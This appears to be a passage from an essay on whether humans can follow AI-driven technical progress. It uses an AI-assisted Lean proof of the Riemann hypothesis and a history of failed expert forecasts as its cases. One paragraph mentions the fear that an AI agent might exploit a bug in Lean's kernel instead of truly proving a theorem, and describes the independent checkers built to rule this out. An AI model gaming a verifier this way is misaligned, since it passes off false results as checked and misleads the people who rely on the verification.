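| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | Complete after 29 years | No short explanation after 50 years |
| Kepler conjecture, 1998 | Complete after 16 years | No short explanation after 28 years |
| Go and chess programs | Never lost, because games have winners | Partial, through study with the programs |
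| Flash crash, 2010 | Exchanges cancelled the worst trades after the close | Official account after 147 days, disputed for years |
| Company code, 2025–26 | Largely handed to automated reviewers | Not measured |

One likely reason is that people can hand checking to a machine and then test the machine. Mathematicians have some reason to trust a proof assistant that has accepted proofs of thousands of known theorems and rejected deliberate mistakes, and they can use it again on the next proof. Gonthier and Hales both relied on proof assistants in this way. Explaining has no such shortcut, because a person has to understand the explanation, and each new result needs a new one.

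But the kinds of "checking" in the table are not equally reliable. Coq verified every step of the four-colour proof, whereas an automated code reviewer can make mistakes, and the company's engineers had less and less time to find out how often it did.

People learned most where they got quick feedback. Go players can try a move, see within seconds how much it hurts their position, and try another. The grandmasters had AlphaZero's solution to every practice puzzle. Regulators studying the flash crash had only one afternoon of trading to examine, and a mathematician who suspects she has found a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem may need months to learn that she hasn't. Software falls in between. Tests quickly show programmers whether their code runs, which helps them get better at producing it, but not whether they understand it. This pattern rests on a handful of cases that differ in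 many other ways, and Go players also had a strong motive to learn because their rivals were learning too.

These cases are famous, which biases the list in two directions. Computers help with many proofs that specialists understand easily, but hardly anyone writes about those, so the list overstates how often people fail to follow a machine's work. Famous problems also attract more effort to check the results. Hales's team spent eleven years on Flyspeck because the Kepler conjecture was nearly four centuries old and the referees' doubt bothered him. An equally long proof of an obscure theorem would probably still not be formally verified. The market data come closest to a full count. Regulators spent nearly five months explaining one crash, but most of the 18,520 smaller events that Johnson and colleagues found have never been investigated individually.

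## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

People devised the strategies of the four-colour and Kepler proofs and left the routine cases to computers. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, Claude supplied some of the main ideas as well, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered all of them.

### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger. In 1896 mathematicians proved a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number. A refined version gives about 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that mathematicians wanted to know how far off such estimates could be, and that in 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected that question to what we now call the zeta function.

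The function starts as a sum over all the whole numbers. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, an illustrated website that an AI model wrote at his request, describes Euler's discovery that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same value:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … = 1/(1 − 2^−s) × 1/(1 − 3^−s) × 1/(1 − 5^−s) × …

This is why facts about the function are also facts about the primes. The sum has a finite value only when s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to complex numbers, which have two parts, like the coordinates of a point on a map. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis, as *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) states it, is that all these other zeros have a first coordinate, or "real part", of exactly 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line. If this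 is true, the error in the estimated count of primes up to x does not grow much faster than √x.

By 2021 computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, and few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. They mainly wanted a proof to find out why it holds.

### A proof without a paper

According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Alpöge worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. He then posted a short note and the 17 million lines of Lean code, in 175,187 files. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* guesses that this is more Lean code than people had ever written. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, about related functions that describe, for example, how the primes are distributed among numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

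In his note, Alpöge says he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He had guided the work to a setting where he expected a simpler argument to carry over, and he writes that Claude then "far outpaced me". A footnote warns that his summary of Claude's parts might make no sense. He expected much shorter versions of the proof to follow quickly.

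In another footnote, he says he amused himself by producing a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began by observing that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. He tells this as a joke and never released the document, but MeteoWeb reported the page count seriously. Printing 17 million lines of code at 68 lines a page would also take 250,000 pages, so the number doesn't show how long a sensible written proof would be.

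Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an easier version of the problem that involves polynomials instead of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point you want to count, there are at most d/10 points. Mathematicians use derivatives to arrange repeated zeros, but they can't differentiate whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift has roughly the same effect as one more repeated zero. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million.

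The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki mapped the whole proof in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Its outline has three steps:

1. Build certain sums over primes that never rise much above √x throughout some very long stretches of numbers.
2. Show that a zero to the right of the line would conflict with this bound, so there are none there.
3. Use the fact that zeros come in mirror pairs. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6, so there are none to the left either.

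The last two steps use well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which needs the theta lifts and much other modern number theory. Someone who has read only this outline would be unable to answer serious questions about it, even if they could repeat it fluently.

### What the checkers checked

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release, so nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof.

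The first was whether the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a formal statement, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described in a refereed journal more than a year earlier. The second was whether the code compiles, and dozens of people reported that it did. The third was whether the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement, and not an easier one with the same name. Two independent tools confirmed that it is.

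The fourth test was whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in Lean. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, decides whether each step follows. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs that year, and some people feared that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but he had just written con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided the usual axioms of set theory are sound. It accepted Alpöge's proof, and so did several checkers written by other people in other programming languages.

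Alpöge's proof was already in formal code that a computer could check, whereas Hales's team had to translate the Kepler proof first. Before anyone outside had reported checking Alpöge's proof, the Oxford number theorist James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% sure it was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The Kepler referees took years to become that confident.

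AI also helped with some of the checking. Sutherland (2026) notes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. But the assistant only set up and ran the checking programs, which anyone with a powerful enough computer could run without it.

None of these tests requires anyone to know what a theta lift is. At the end of their statement, the communities say they look forward to work that will explain the new ideas.

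Checking the code also does not guarantee that a proof written in English is correct. OpenAI had announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that the company had fully formalized its results in Lean. A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Lean may therefore have confirmed the theorem by a different argument from the one people were reading. A mathematician could master the written proof without knowing why the checked proof works, or whether the written one is correct.

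Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof. But the problem returns when anyone writes an explanation of the proof. Readers can be confident in the theorem but can't trust every paragraph of the explanation.

A proof in plain English can also be hard to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

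### The attempts to explain it

At least ten accounts of the main ideas appeared within a day, according to Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician in Zagreb. He estimated that they covered the easiest 15 to 20% of the proof. Longer attempts to explain the proof followed.

| Date | Attempt | Use of AI | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–22 November | Michael Rubinstein's guide, 164 pages and then 265 | Written with Claude, Codex and Gemini | The main estimate depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses |
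| 25 November | Luke Sernau and colleagues' shorter Lean proof | Written with Claude | Complete, but still in code |
| By early December | The Zagreb team's article | Dozens of AI agents over four days | Could take a specialist several years to check |
| 2 December | Olga Holtz's six-page note | Not established | One arithmetic bound |

Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, calls his guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a work in progress. The guide shows in classical terms how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses, but proves none of them outright and takes some facts from the Lean code.

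Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the code and kept exactly the same theorems. Their compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's tests on 26 November.

In five days, these cuts took the shortest complete version from far longer than anyone could read in a lifetime to something one person could perhaps get through. At 100 lines of Lean a day, 250 days a year, a mathematician would need 680 years to study the original, twelve for the readable edition, and about three for the compact one, though its lines may be denser and slower to read. AI agents usually leave their proofs longer than necessary, but here a few people working with one removed more than 99% of the lines.

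The Zagreb team went furthest in turning the code into prose. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Slijepčević says the basic structure was not especially hard to understand with AI tools, but the "theta tower" was. He compares it to a very deep hole that they had to dig out layer by layer. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to stop the agents from getting lost in it. Slijepčević calls this a feat of engineering and only to a lesser degree of mathematics. The team did learn that some key steps rely on earlier results by the Croatian mathematicians Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, a connection not noted in the code.

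He says a professional mathematician could now read and check the entire proof, though it would probably take several years. He wants a shorter proof that people can grasp more intuitively, and believes one exists. One of his ideas is to use something from deep inside Claude and Alpöge's proof to repair one of the elegant but incomplete proofs people already have.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short route from an estimate about primes to the Riemann hypothesis, and restates what remains of that estimate in a tidier form. This is useful, but the six-page note is not a complete proof, because it leaves out a necessary bound. Holtz writes in the abstract that the arithmetic bound for one contribution "is *not* derived here" (her emphasis). MeteoWeb nevertheless presented the note as the accessible version everyone had been waiting for, and its title suggests the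 same.

Rubinstein, Naskręcki, Slijepčević and Holtz all seem to have found that people quickly learned why the estimate implies the hypothesis, but that it was much harder to explain why the estimate holds. Only the Zagreb team claims to have written that part out in full. Nobody has reported questioning a specialist about it without AI, so it is too early to call the result explained in Heidari and Mohseni's sense.

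### Results at different stages of digestion

Tao placed the proof in a wider picture on the day it appeared. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were:

- a human-readable proof, also formalised in Lean, that an idealised fluid without friction can develop infinite speeds
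- a readable but incomplete proof that the same can happen in the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction
- the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which existed only in Lean

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the result that people understood least of the three, while nobody outside the team had yet checked the Navier–Stokes claim, even though people could read a 79-page paper about it. This would hardly have been possible when a referee had to read a proof to check it.

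OpenAI's October release raises the same problem on a larger scale. Torres cites the *Quanta* journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who counted 377 results and adds that most came from a single prompt. The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts, probably because some results have more than one. Anyone calculating the share of results that have been explained would need to use the same unit throughout, since 100 explained results would be 27% of 377 but 14% of 722. The number of verified results was also uncertain because, as Buzzard noted in November, nobody had yet applied his tests to many of the results.

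OpenAI's work included two papers on a weaker claim, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that the zeros in question have real parts between 0 and 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that they also keep some fixed distance from the edges of that strip. One OpenAI paper rules out zeros with real parts above 7/8, and the other rules out those above 11/12. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) is shorter and more readable, but it only rules out real parts above 599/600. Its readers learn why there is a gap, but not why the gap is at least 1/8 wide, which is 75 times the width Ji proves.

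About six weeks after the October release, Alpöge's proof superseded both results with a much stronger theorem. Someone who had spent those weeks studying OpenAI's papers would have understood a theorem just as it was superseded. The papers' methods may still be worth knowing, and a specialist who knew them might find the newer proof easier. But when results arrive this fast, people have little time to digest one before the next, as the speed version predicts.

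Mathematicians were reworking and extending an earlier result from Claude within two months. In August, after failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a way to show that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on the line and are simple, meaning not repeated. Anthropic says that Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it, and that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined the work. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an improvement to 67.35% by Knausgård from October, though the titles of those works don't show whether either mathematician used AI. Claude's August result built on existing methods, while the November proof required far more machinery, so mathematicians may take much longer to rework and extend it.

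### Did people follow it?

By early December 2026, the answer depended on what "follow" means.

| Meaning | Had people followed the proof? |
|---|---|
| Foresee | They expected the hypothesis to be true, but not a proof so soon |
| Check | Yes, within a day |
| Explain | The outline, but probably not the main estimate |
| Use | Yes, almost at once |
| Extend | Not yet, as far as anyone had reported |
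| Direct | Partly |

The theorem was easy to use because a mathematician needs only its statement. International Business Times noted that many existing results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these all became unconditional once the proof held up. Mathematicians also quickly found uses for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *On the work of Jacob Tsimerman* (2026) cites a 13 October paper on its applications.

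How far Alpöge directed the work is less clear. He chose the problem and the general approach, and discussed the timing of the announcement with Anthropic's leadership. Claude chose the length of the chain of theta lifts and many of the steps that made it work. In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, Alpöge could give reasons for his approach but was in a weak position to reject a proposal about mathematics he hadn't mastered. He still had more control than someone who typed one prompt and received a finished proof.

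Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that, a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. They misjudged the date even though number theorists had correctly believed for decades that the hypothesis was true.

The definition of "unenhanced" changes the answer again, even for a single meaning of "follow".

| What an unenhanced person may use | Could they check the proof? | Could they explain it? |
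|---|---|---|
| Memory and speech only | No | No |
| Pen and paper as well | Perhaps, after several years | Not yet |
| Ordinary computers, but no AI | Yes, within a day | Perhaps the outline |
| An AI tutor while studying, but not in the examination | Yes | The outline; the rest is untested |
| AI in the examination too | Yes | Probably |

A believer in the comprehension prediction and a sceptic would agree about everything that happened between 20 November and early December. But the believer could choose "explain" and "no AI" and say that this proof is just what the prediction describes, while the sceptic could choose "check" and "ordinary computers" and say that people kept up easily.

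The case also exposes a gap in these definitions. Suppose a mathematician who refuses to use AI studies the Zagreb team's article for three years with only pen and paper, and can then defend every step. Dozens of AI agents helped to prepare the article, but most people would probably still call her unenhanced, as they would someone who learned from a textbook. If so, even a rule against AI assistants allows a great deal of help from AI in written form. The rules for a test would have to state whether candidates may read explanations that AI wrote.

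The case is still very weak evidence for the depth version of the prediction. The original code was too long for anyone to read, but that length was particular to one version of the proof, which the compact edition replaced in five days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years, and only two weeks had passed.

### The Clay Institute's conditions

Mathematics already has an institutional test for this proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offers $1 million for a solution of each of its Millennium Prize Problems, including this one. International Business Times lists three conditions that a solution must meet before the institute considers awarding the prize:

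1. A qualifying outlet has published it.
2. At least two years have passed since publication.
3. The mathematical community generally accepts it.

The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, a day after the Lean certification, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026). An archive of code on Alpöge's website is presumably not a qualifying publication. Even if a journal published the proof in January 2027, the institute wouldn't consider a prize before January 2029.

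These conditions are better than most statements of the comprehension prediction, because the institute fixed them before anyone had a proof, and they require time to pass. But the institute could still pay for a proof that no person can defend in full, because the conditions require "general acceptance", which isn't the same as explanation. Slijepčević says mathematicians already accept that the proof is correct, although few if any can explain all of it. They also accepted the four-colour theorem without a short explanation.

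The first condition might make that less likely. Somebody has to write a publishable version, and a journal that requires more than a Lean certificate will have to find referees who can follow the argument. The two-year wait would give specialists time to study it. If the institute then asked several of them to defend the main estimate without AI, the prize would test whether specialists can explain the proof as well as whether they accept it.

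## What failed expert forecasts show

A week before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, yet other people had checked his within a day. Such a large miss would suggest that people are losing track of technical progress only if they can't follow what they failed to foresee. The history of atomic power is a good test of whether they can, because historians know both what physicists expected and how soon they understood what they found instead.

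### Rutherford's moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the remark in full, but the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) left out the qualification and reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

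Rutherford had a good reason for the remark. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but Rutherford later said that only one proton in a hundred million hit its target. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

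Rutherford was right about the methods of 1933, but his remark was a poor guide to the next ten years. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor on 2 December 1942. The optimists had not foreseen it either. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship", but better aim did not solve it. Badash and colleagues point out that everyone was thinking about how to improve known processes, and nobody expected a nucleus to break into two large pieces.

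Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, came closest. Rutherford's remark bothered him, and he realised that if some element absorbed one neutron and gave out two, those two could release four, and so on in a chain reaction. He took an early version of the idea, using protons, to Rutherford, and told a friend that he was thrown out of the office. From 1934 he filed patents on a neutron chain reaction, but he wrongly thought beryllium would sustain one. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty asking it to withdraw his patent. That month, two chemists in Berlin made the discovery he needed, and in January he cabled London to disregard his letter.

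| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1934 | Fermi's group in Rome fires neutrons at uranium and seems to produce new, heavier elements |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find that one product is barium, a much lighter element |
| Christmas 1938 | Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch work out that the uranium nucleus has split |
| 13 January 1939 | Frisch detects the energetic fragments |
| March and April 1939 | Teams in Paris and New York find that each split releases two or more neutrons |
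| September 1939 | Niels Bohr and John Wheeler publish a detailed theory |

Meitner and Frisch compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid. An extra neutron can make it stretch, and the positive charges at the two ends then push each other apart until the drop breaks at the neck. The lost mass corresponded to about 200 million electronvolts, close to their estimate of the fragments' energy. When Frisch explained this to Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" In California, Robert Oppenheimer at first "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence, and within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons.

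Physicists failed to foresee fission but understood it within weeks of learning that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium. Fermi's group had probably been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it, however, so the explanation came more than four years after the first experiment. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces, but her colleagues ignored her. The delay shows that specialists can misread a result for years while believing they understand it. It doesn't suggest that fission was too hard for them to understand, since Meitner and Frisch explained it with a familiar comparison and a rough calculation.

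### Simon's machines arrive late

Herbert Simon made the opposite mistake. In a November 1957 talk, published the next year with Allen Newell, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. The Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a computer program settled in 1996, could count as the theorem. If it does, both forecasts were about thirty years early. In 1965 Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could not.

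Simon understood the technology when he made his mistaken forecast. He and Newell had helped to write one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic, and they could explain how it worked. Rutherford was also wrong about what would happen next in his field, though he knew as much about splitting nuclei as anyone alive.

Simon's case also shows a bias in treating surprise as evidence that progress is outrunning people. If an invention that comes early counts as such evidence, then one that comes thirty years late should count as evidence that people are outrunning progress, but hardly anyone would draw that conclusion. An invention's timing relative to a forecast is evidence about the forecaster's sense of pace, but it is very little evidence about whether specialists can explain the invention.

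### Experts on politics

Rutherford and Simon are only two people, and writers remember them because they were wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered roughly 82,000 probability estimates over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

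As a group, the experts did about as well as someone who gives each possible answer a probability of one-third, and simple statistical rules did better. Specialists were no more accurate about their own region than experts on other regions were. Events the experts had called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen.

Overconfidence can give experts a bad score even when their knowledge is good, so these results don't show that the experts knew nothing. A common way to score such forecasts is to count the answer that happened as 1 and the others as 0, square the difference between each probability and its outcome, and add the squares, so that lower scores are better. Suppose an expert can pick the right answer 60% of the time.

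| What she says | Average score |
|---|---|
| One-third for each answer, ignoring what she knows | 0.67 |
| 100% for her favourite | 0.80 |
| 60% for her favourite and 20% for each of the others | 0.56 |

A forecaster with the same knowledge can score better or worse than a person who knows nothing, depending on how accurately she states her uncertainty. A bad score can therefore come from overconfidence rather than a poor understanding of the subject. Similarly, Tetlock found that experts who explained everything through one big idea tended to be more confident and less accurate than those who drew on many.

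His study is weaker evidence about comprehension than about foresight for another reason. After a government falls, an expert can nearly always explain why, but there is no equivalent of Frisch's experiment to show whether the explanation is right.

### Twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, which they reduced to a single date. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and about a third of those they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The fifteen predictions that had already failed had put it about as far ahead as the later ones did. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions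 fell within five years of the predictor's expected lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong then compared the groups properly.

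| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though each is small. People who worked on general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work.

Armstrong and Sotala give a good reason to expect anyone's predicted dates for human-level AI to be poor. People become good at judgements when they make many similar ones and soon learn which were right, but human-level AI would arrive only once, and most forecasters would wait decades to find out if they were right. They also distinguish "grind", such as the steady improvement of computer chips, from insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. For their example of insight, the Riemann hypothesis, they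 thought the problem's age hinted that a proof was probably not close, but warned that any such forecast would need very wide error bars, and the proof came fourteen years later.

A specialist explaining a finished proof is in a much better position than one predicting when a discovery will be made. She can test her explanation on examples, and colleagues can tell her within a week if she has misunderstood a step. So people may be competent at explaining discoveries even if they are very bad at predicting when those discoveries will happen.

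### Kurzweil's 2019

In 1999 Kurzweil published a detailed description of life in 2019. When the year was over, Stuart Armstrong split it into 105 separate statements and asked volunteers to judge them. According to Slashdot, 34 people returned 3,078 judgements:

| Verdict | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

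Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality hurt his accuracy the most. All the assessors rejected his forecast that ordinary phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected through glasses. One of the statements they rated most accurate, that the human underclass would still be an issue, had little to do with technology. Volunteers had earlier found his predictions for 2009 about evenly divided between right and wrong. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that in 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86%.

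Some of Kurzweil's predictions may turn out to be right about the technology but a decade too early. By his own standard, a missed date is still a serious mistake. In a talk reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says that he began studying technological change because companies so often get the timing wrong.

The poor score gives us less reason to trust his date of 2045. It is almost no evidence either way about comprehension, because people's understanding can't be tested on a kind of phone call that didn't exist.

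### Forecasts that were too cautious

More recent forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a tournament held from June to October 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate on them overall.

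Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

A single surprise of this size could be bad luck, since someone who gives 43 unrelated events a 2.3% chance each should expect about one of them to happen. But both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. These misses are related, because one mistake about the pace of AI could explain them all, but they do look like the result of a mistake rather than bad luck.

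The olympiad shows even more clearly than fission that people can understand a result that forecasters failed to predict. Forecasters had thought the result very unlikely, yet mathematicians could read, understand and mark the proofs within days. However, nobody could say in detail how the systems had found them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) describes a similar forecasting error. The median expert surveyed expected the best AI system to solve 14% of problems on a difficult programming test by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, but warned that the test's problems change, so scores on later sets could be lower.

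A median can hide wide disagreement. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts from the institute's regular panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The most optimistic quarter put it at about 81% by 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter at about 30%. Alpöge's proof came in 2026, little more than a year after the survey. It makes the pessimists' forecasts look worse, but it can't show that the optimists expected progress to be too slow, because a solution in 2026 is consistent with an 81% chance by 2040.

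### Why blunders mislead

A collection of famous mistakes doesn't show how often experts are wrong, because it leaves out the times they were right. Suppose experts dismiss a thousand bold ideas and are right about 950 of them. A book of the other fifty would contain only failures. In 1900, an American chemist wondered whether radium discs would soon light bicycles. Anyone who told him not to expect this was right, but people don't quote correct dismissals like that.

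Selection also skews AI forecasts towards early dates. AI Impacts points out that optimists are more likely to become experts and that publishers are more likely to print optimistic forecasts. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level machines within about forty years. Armstrong and Sotala recorded each survey as one prediction, the median, so dozens of cautious answers could count no more than one person's optimistic forecast. AI Impacts still considers AI forecasts potentially fairly informative, though less reliable than many other kinds.

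Hindsight causes a different problem. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Later they asked the same students to remember their answers. Most overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Bohr may have made the same mistake when he said physicists should have seen fission coming. Hindsight can also make a discovery seem easier to understand than it was, so a record from the time, such as the date of Frisch's experiment, is better evidence than memory.

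The last problem is vagueness. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, which scored Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, observed that charitable readers will call a vague prediction basically true and less charitable ones will call it false. The results for 2019 give a rough measure of this disagreement. Assessors marked each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false), so the standard deviation of their marks is 0 if they all agree and 2 if half choose each extreme. The average across statements was 0.97. The highest, 1.7, was for a statement that computers would be so common that it would rarely matter if a student didn't have one. Readers could reasonably disagree about what "rarely" meant.

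The comprehension prediction would probably do worse. Suppose the list had included a 106th statement, that by 2019 unenhanced people could no longer follow technical progress. Assessors' answers would have depended more on how they interpreted the statement than on what had happened by 2019. One who thought of her phone would have marked it false, while one who thought of the papers in her own field might have marked it true.

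Vagueness also makes it easier for forecasters to excuse their failures. When Tetlock asked his experts about forecasts that had failed, some said that they were only off on timing, or that the event had almost happened. He could show them the date they had given. The prediction that technical progress will outrun human comprehension usually has no date, so someone who believes it doesn't have to admit that the timing was off.

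These forecasts justify wide uncertainty about when any particular advance will come. They are also a reason to distrust people who are sure that something won't happen soon, as many physicists were in 1936, and people who offer a firm timetable, as Simon did. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous claims about AI, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, and similarly found that experts were generally overconfident. Missed forecasts are at most weak evidence that technical progress will outrun comprehension, since specialists have failed to predict advances that they soon understood.

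### When surprise might be a warning

Still, repeated surprise may be worth taking seriously. Between 1935 and 1938, chemists tried to identify as many as sixteen radioactive products of uranium, and thought that ten of them were new elements heavier than uranium. The growing list was a sign that they misunderstood what neutrons do to uranium, but they noticed the mistake only when barium turned up. Specialists who keep getting unexpected results today may also be misunderstanding their subject without noticing. They may feel that they understand each result after reading about it, but given the illusion of explanatory depth, that feeling is weak evidence that they do.

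Forecasters who learn from experience should sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low. If they underestimate AI year after year, they are not adjusting to its pace as fast as it changes. But this is a failure to predict the speed of progress, which is different from failing to understand the results. A number theorist could underestimate every year how many theorems AI will prove and still be able to explain all of them.

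To find out whether surprise gives early warning, researchers would need to measure it. A standard measure of the surprise from an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p), in bits. The olympiad gold gave the superforecasters 5.4 bits of surprise and the experts 3.5. But some subjects are unpredictable however well people understand them. A fair coin toss always gives one bit of surprise, which is what anyone who understands coins should expect. The useful figure is therefore *excess* surprise, a forecaster's actual surprise minus the average surprise her own probabilities imply. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters should have expected about 0.16 bits. Over many questions, a forecaster with well-judged probabilities will have an average excess close to zero.

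Every January, specialists in several fields could give probabilities for a list of possible results in their own subject. A year or two later, other people would test how much of a random sample of the field's new results the specialists could explain, as in the test proposed for number theory. Excess surprise would be a useful warning if it tended to rise shortly before the explained share fell. If it rose while the explained share held steady, specialists would be meeting surprising results that they could still explain, as happened in 1939. The share might also fall without any excess surprise, because specialists could correctly predict a large number of results that they could not explain. LEAP already collects forecasts from experts every few months, so the expensive part would be the examinations.

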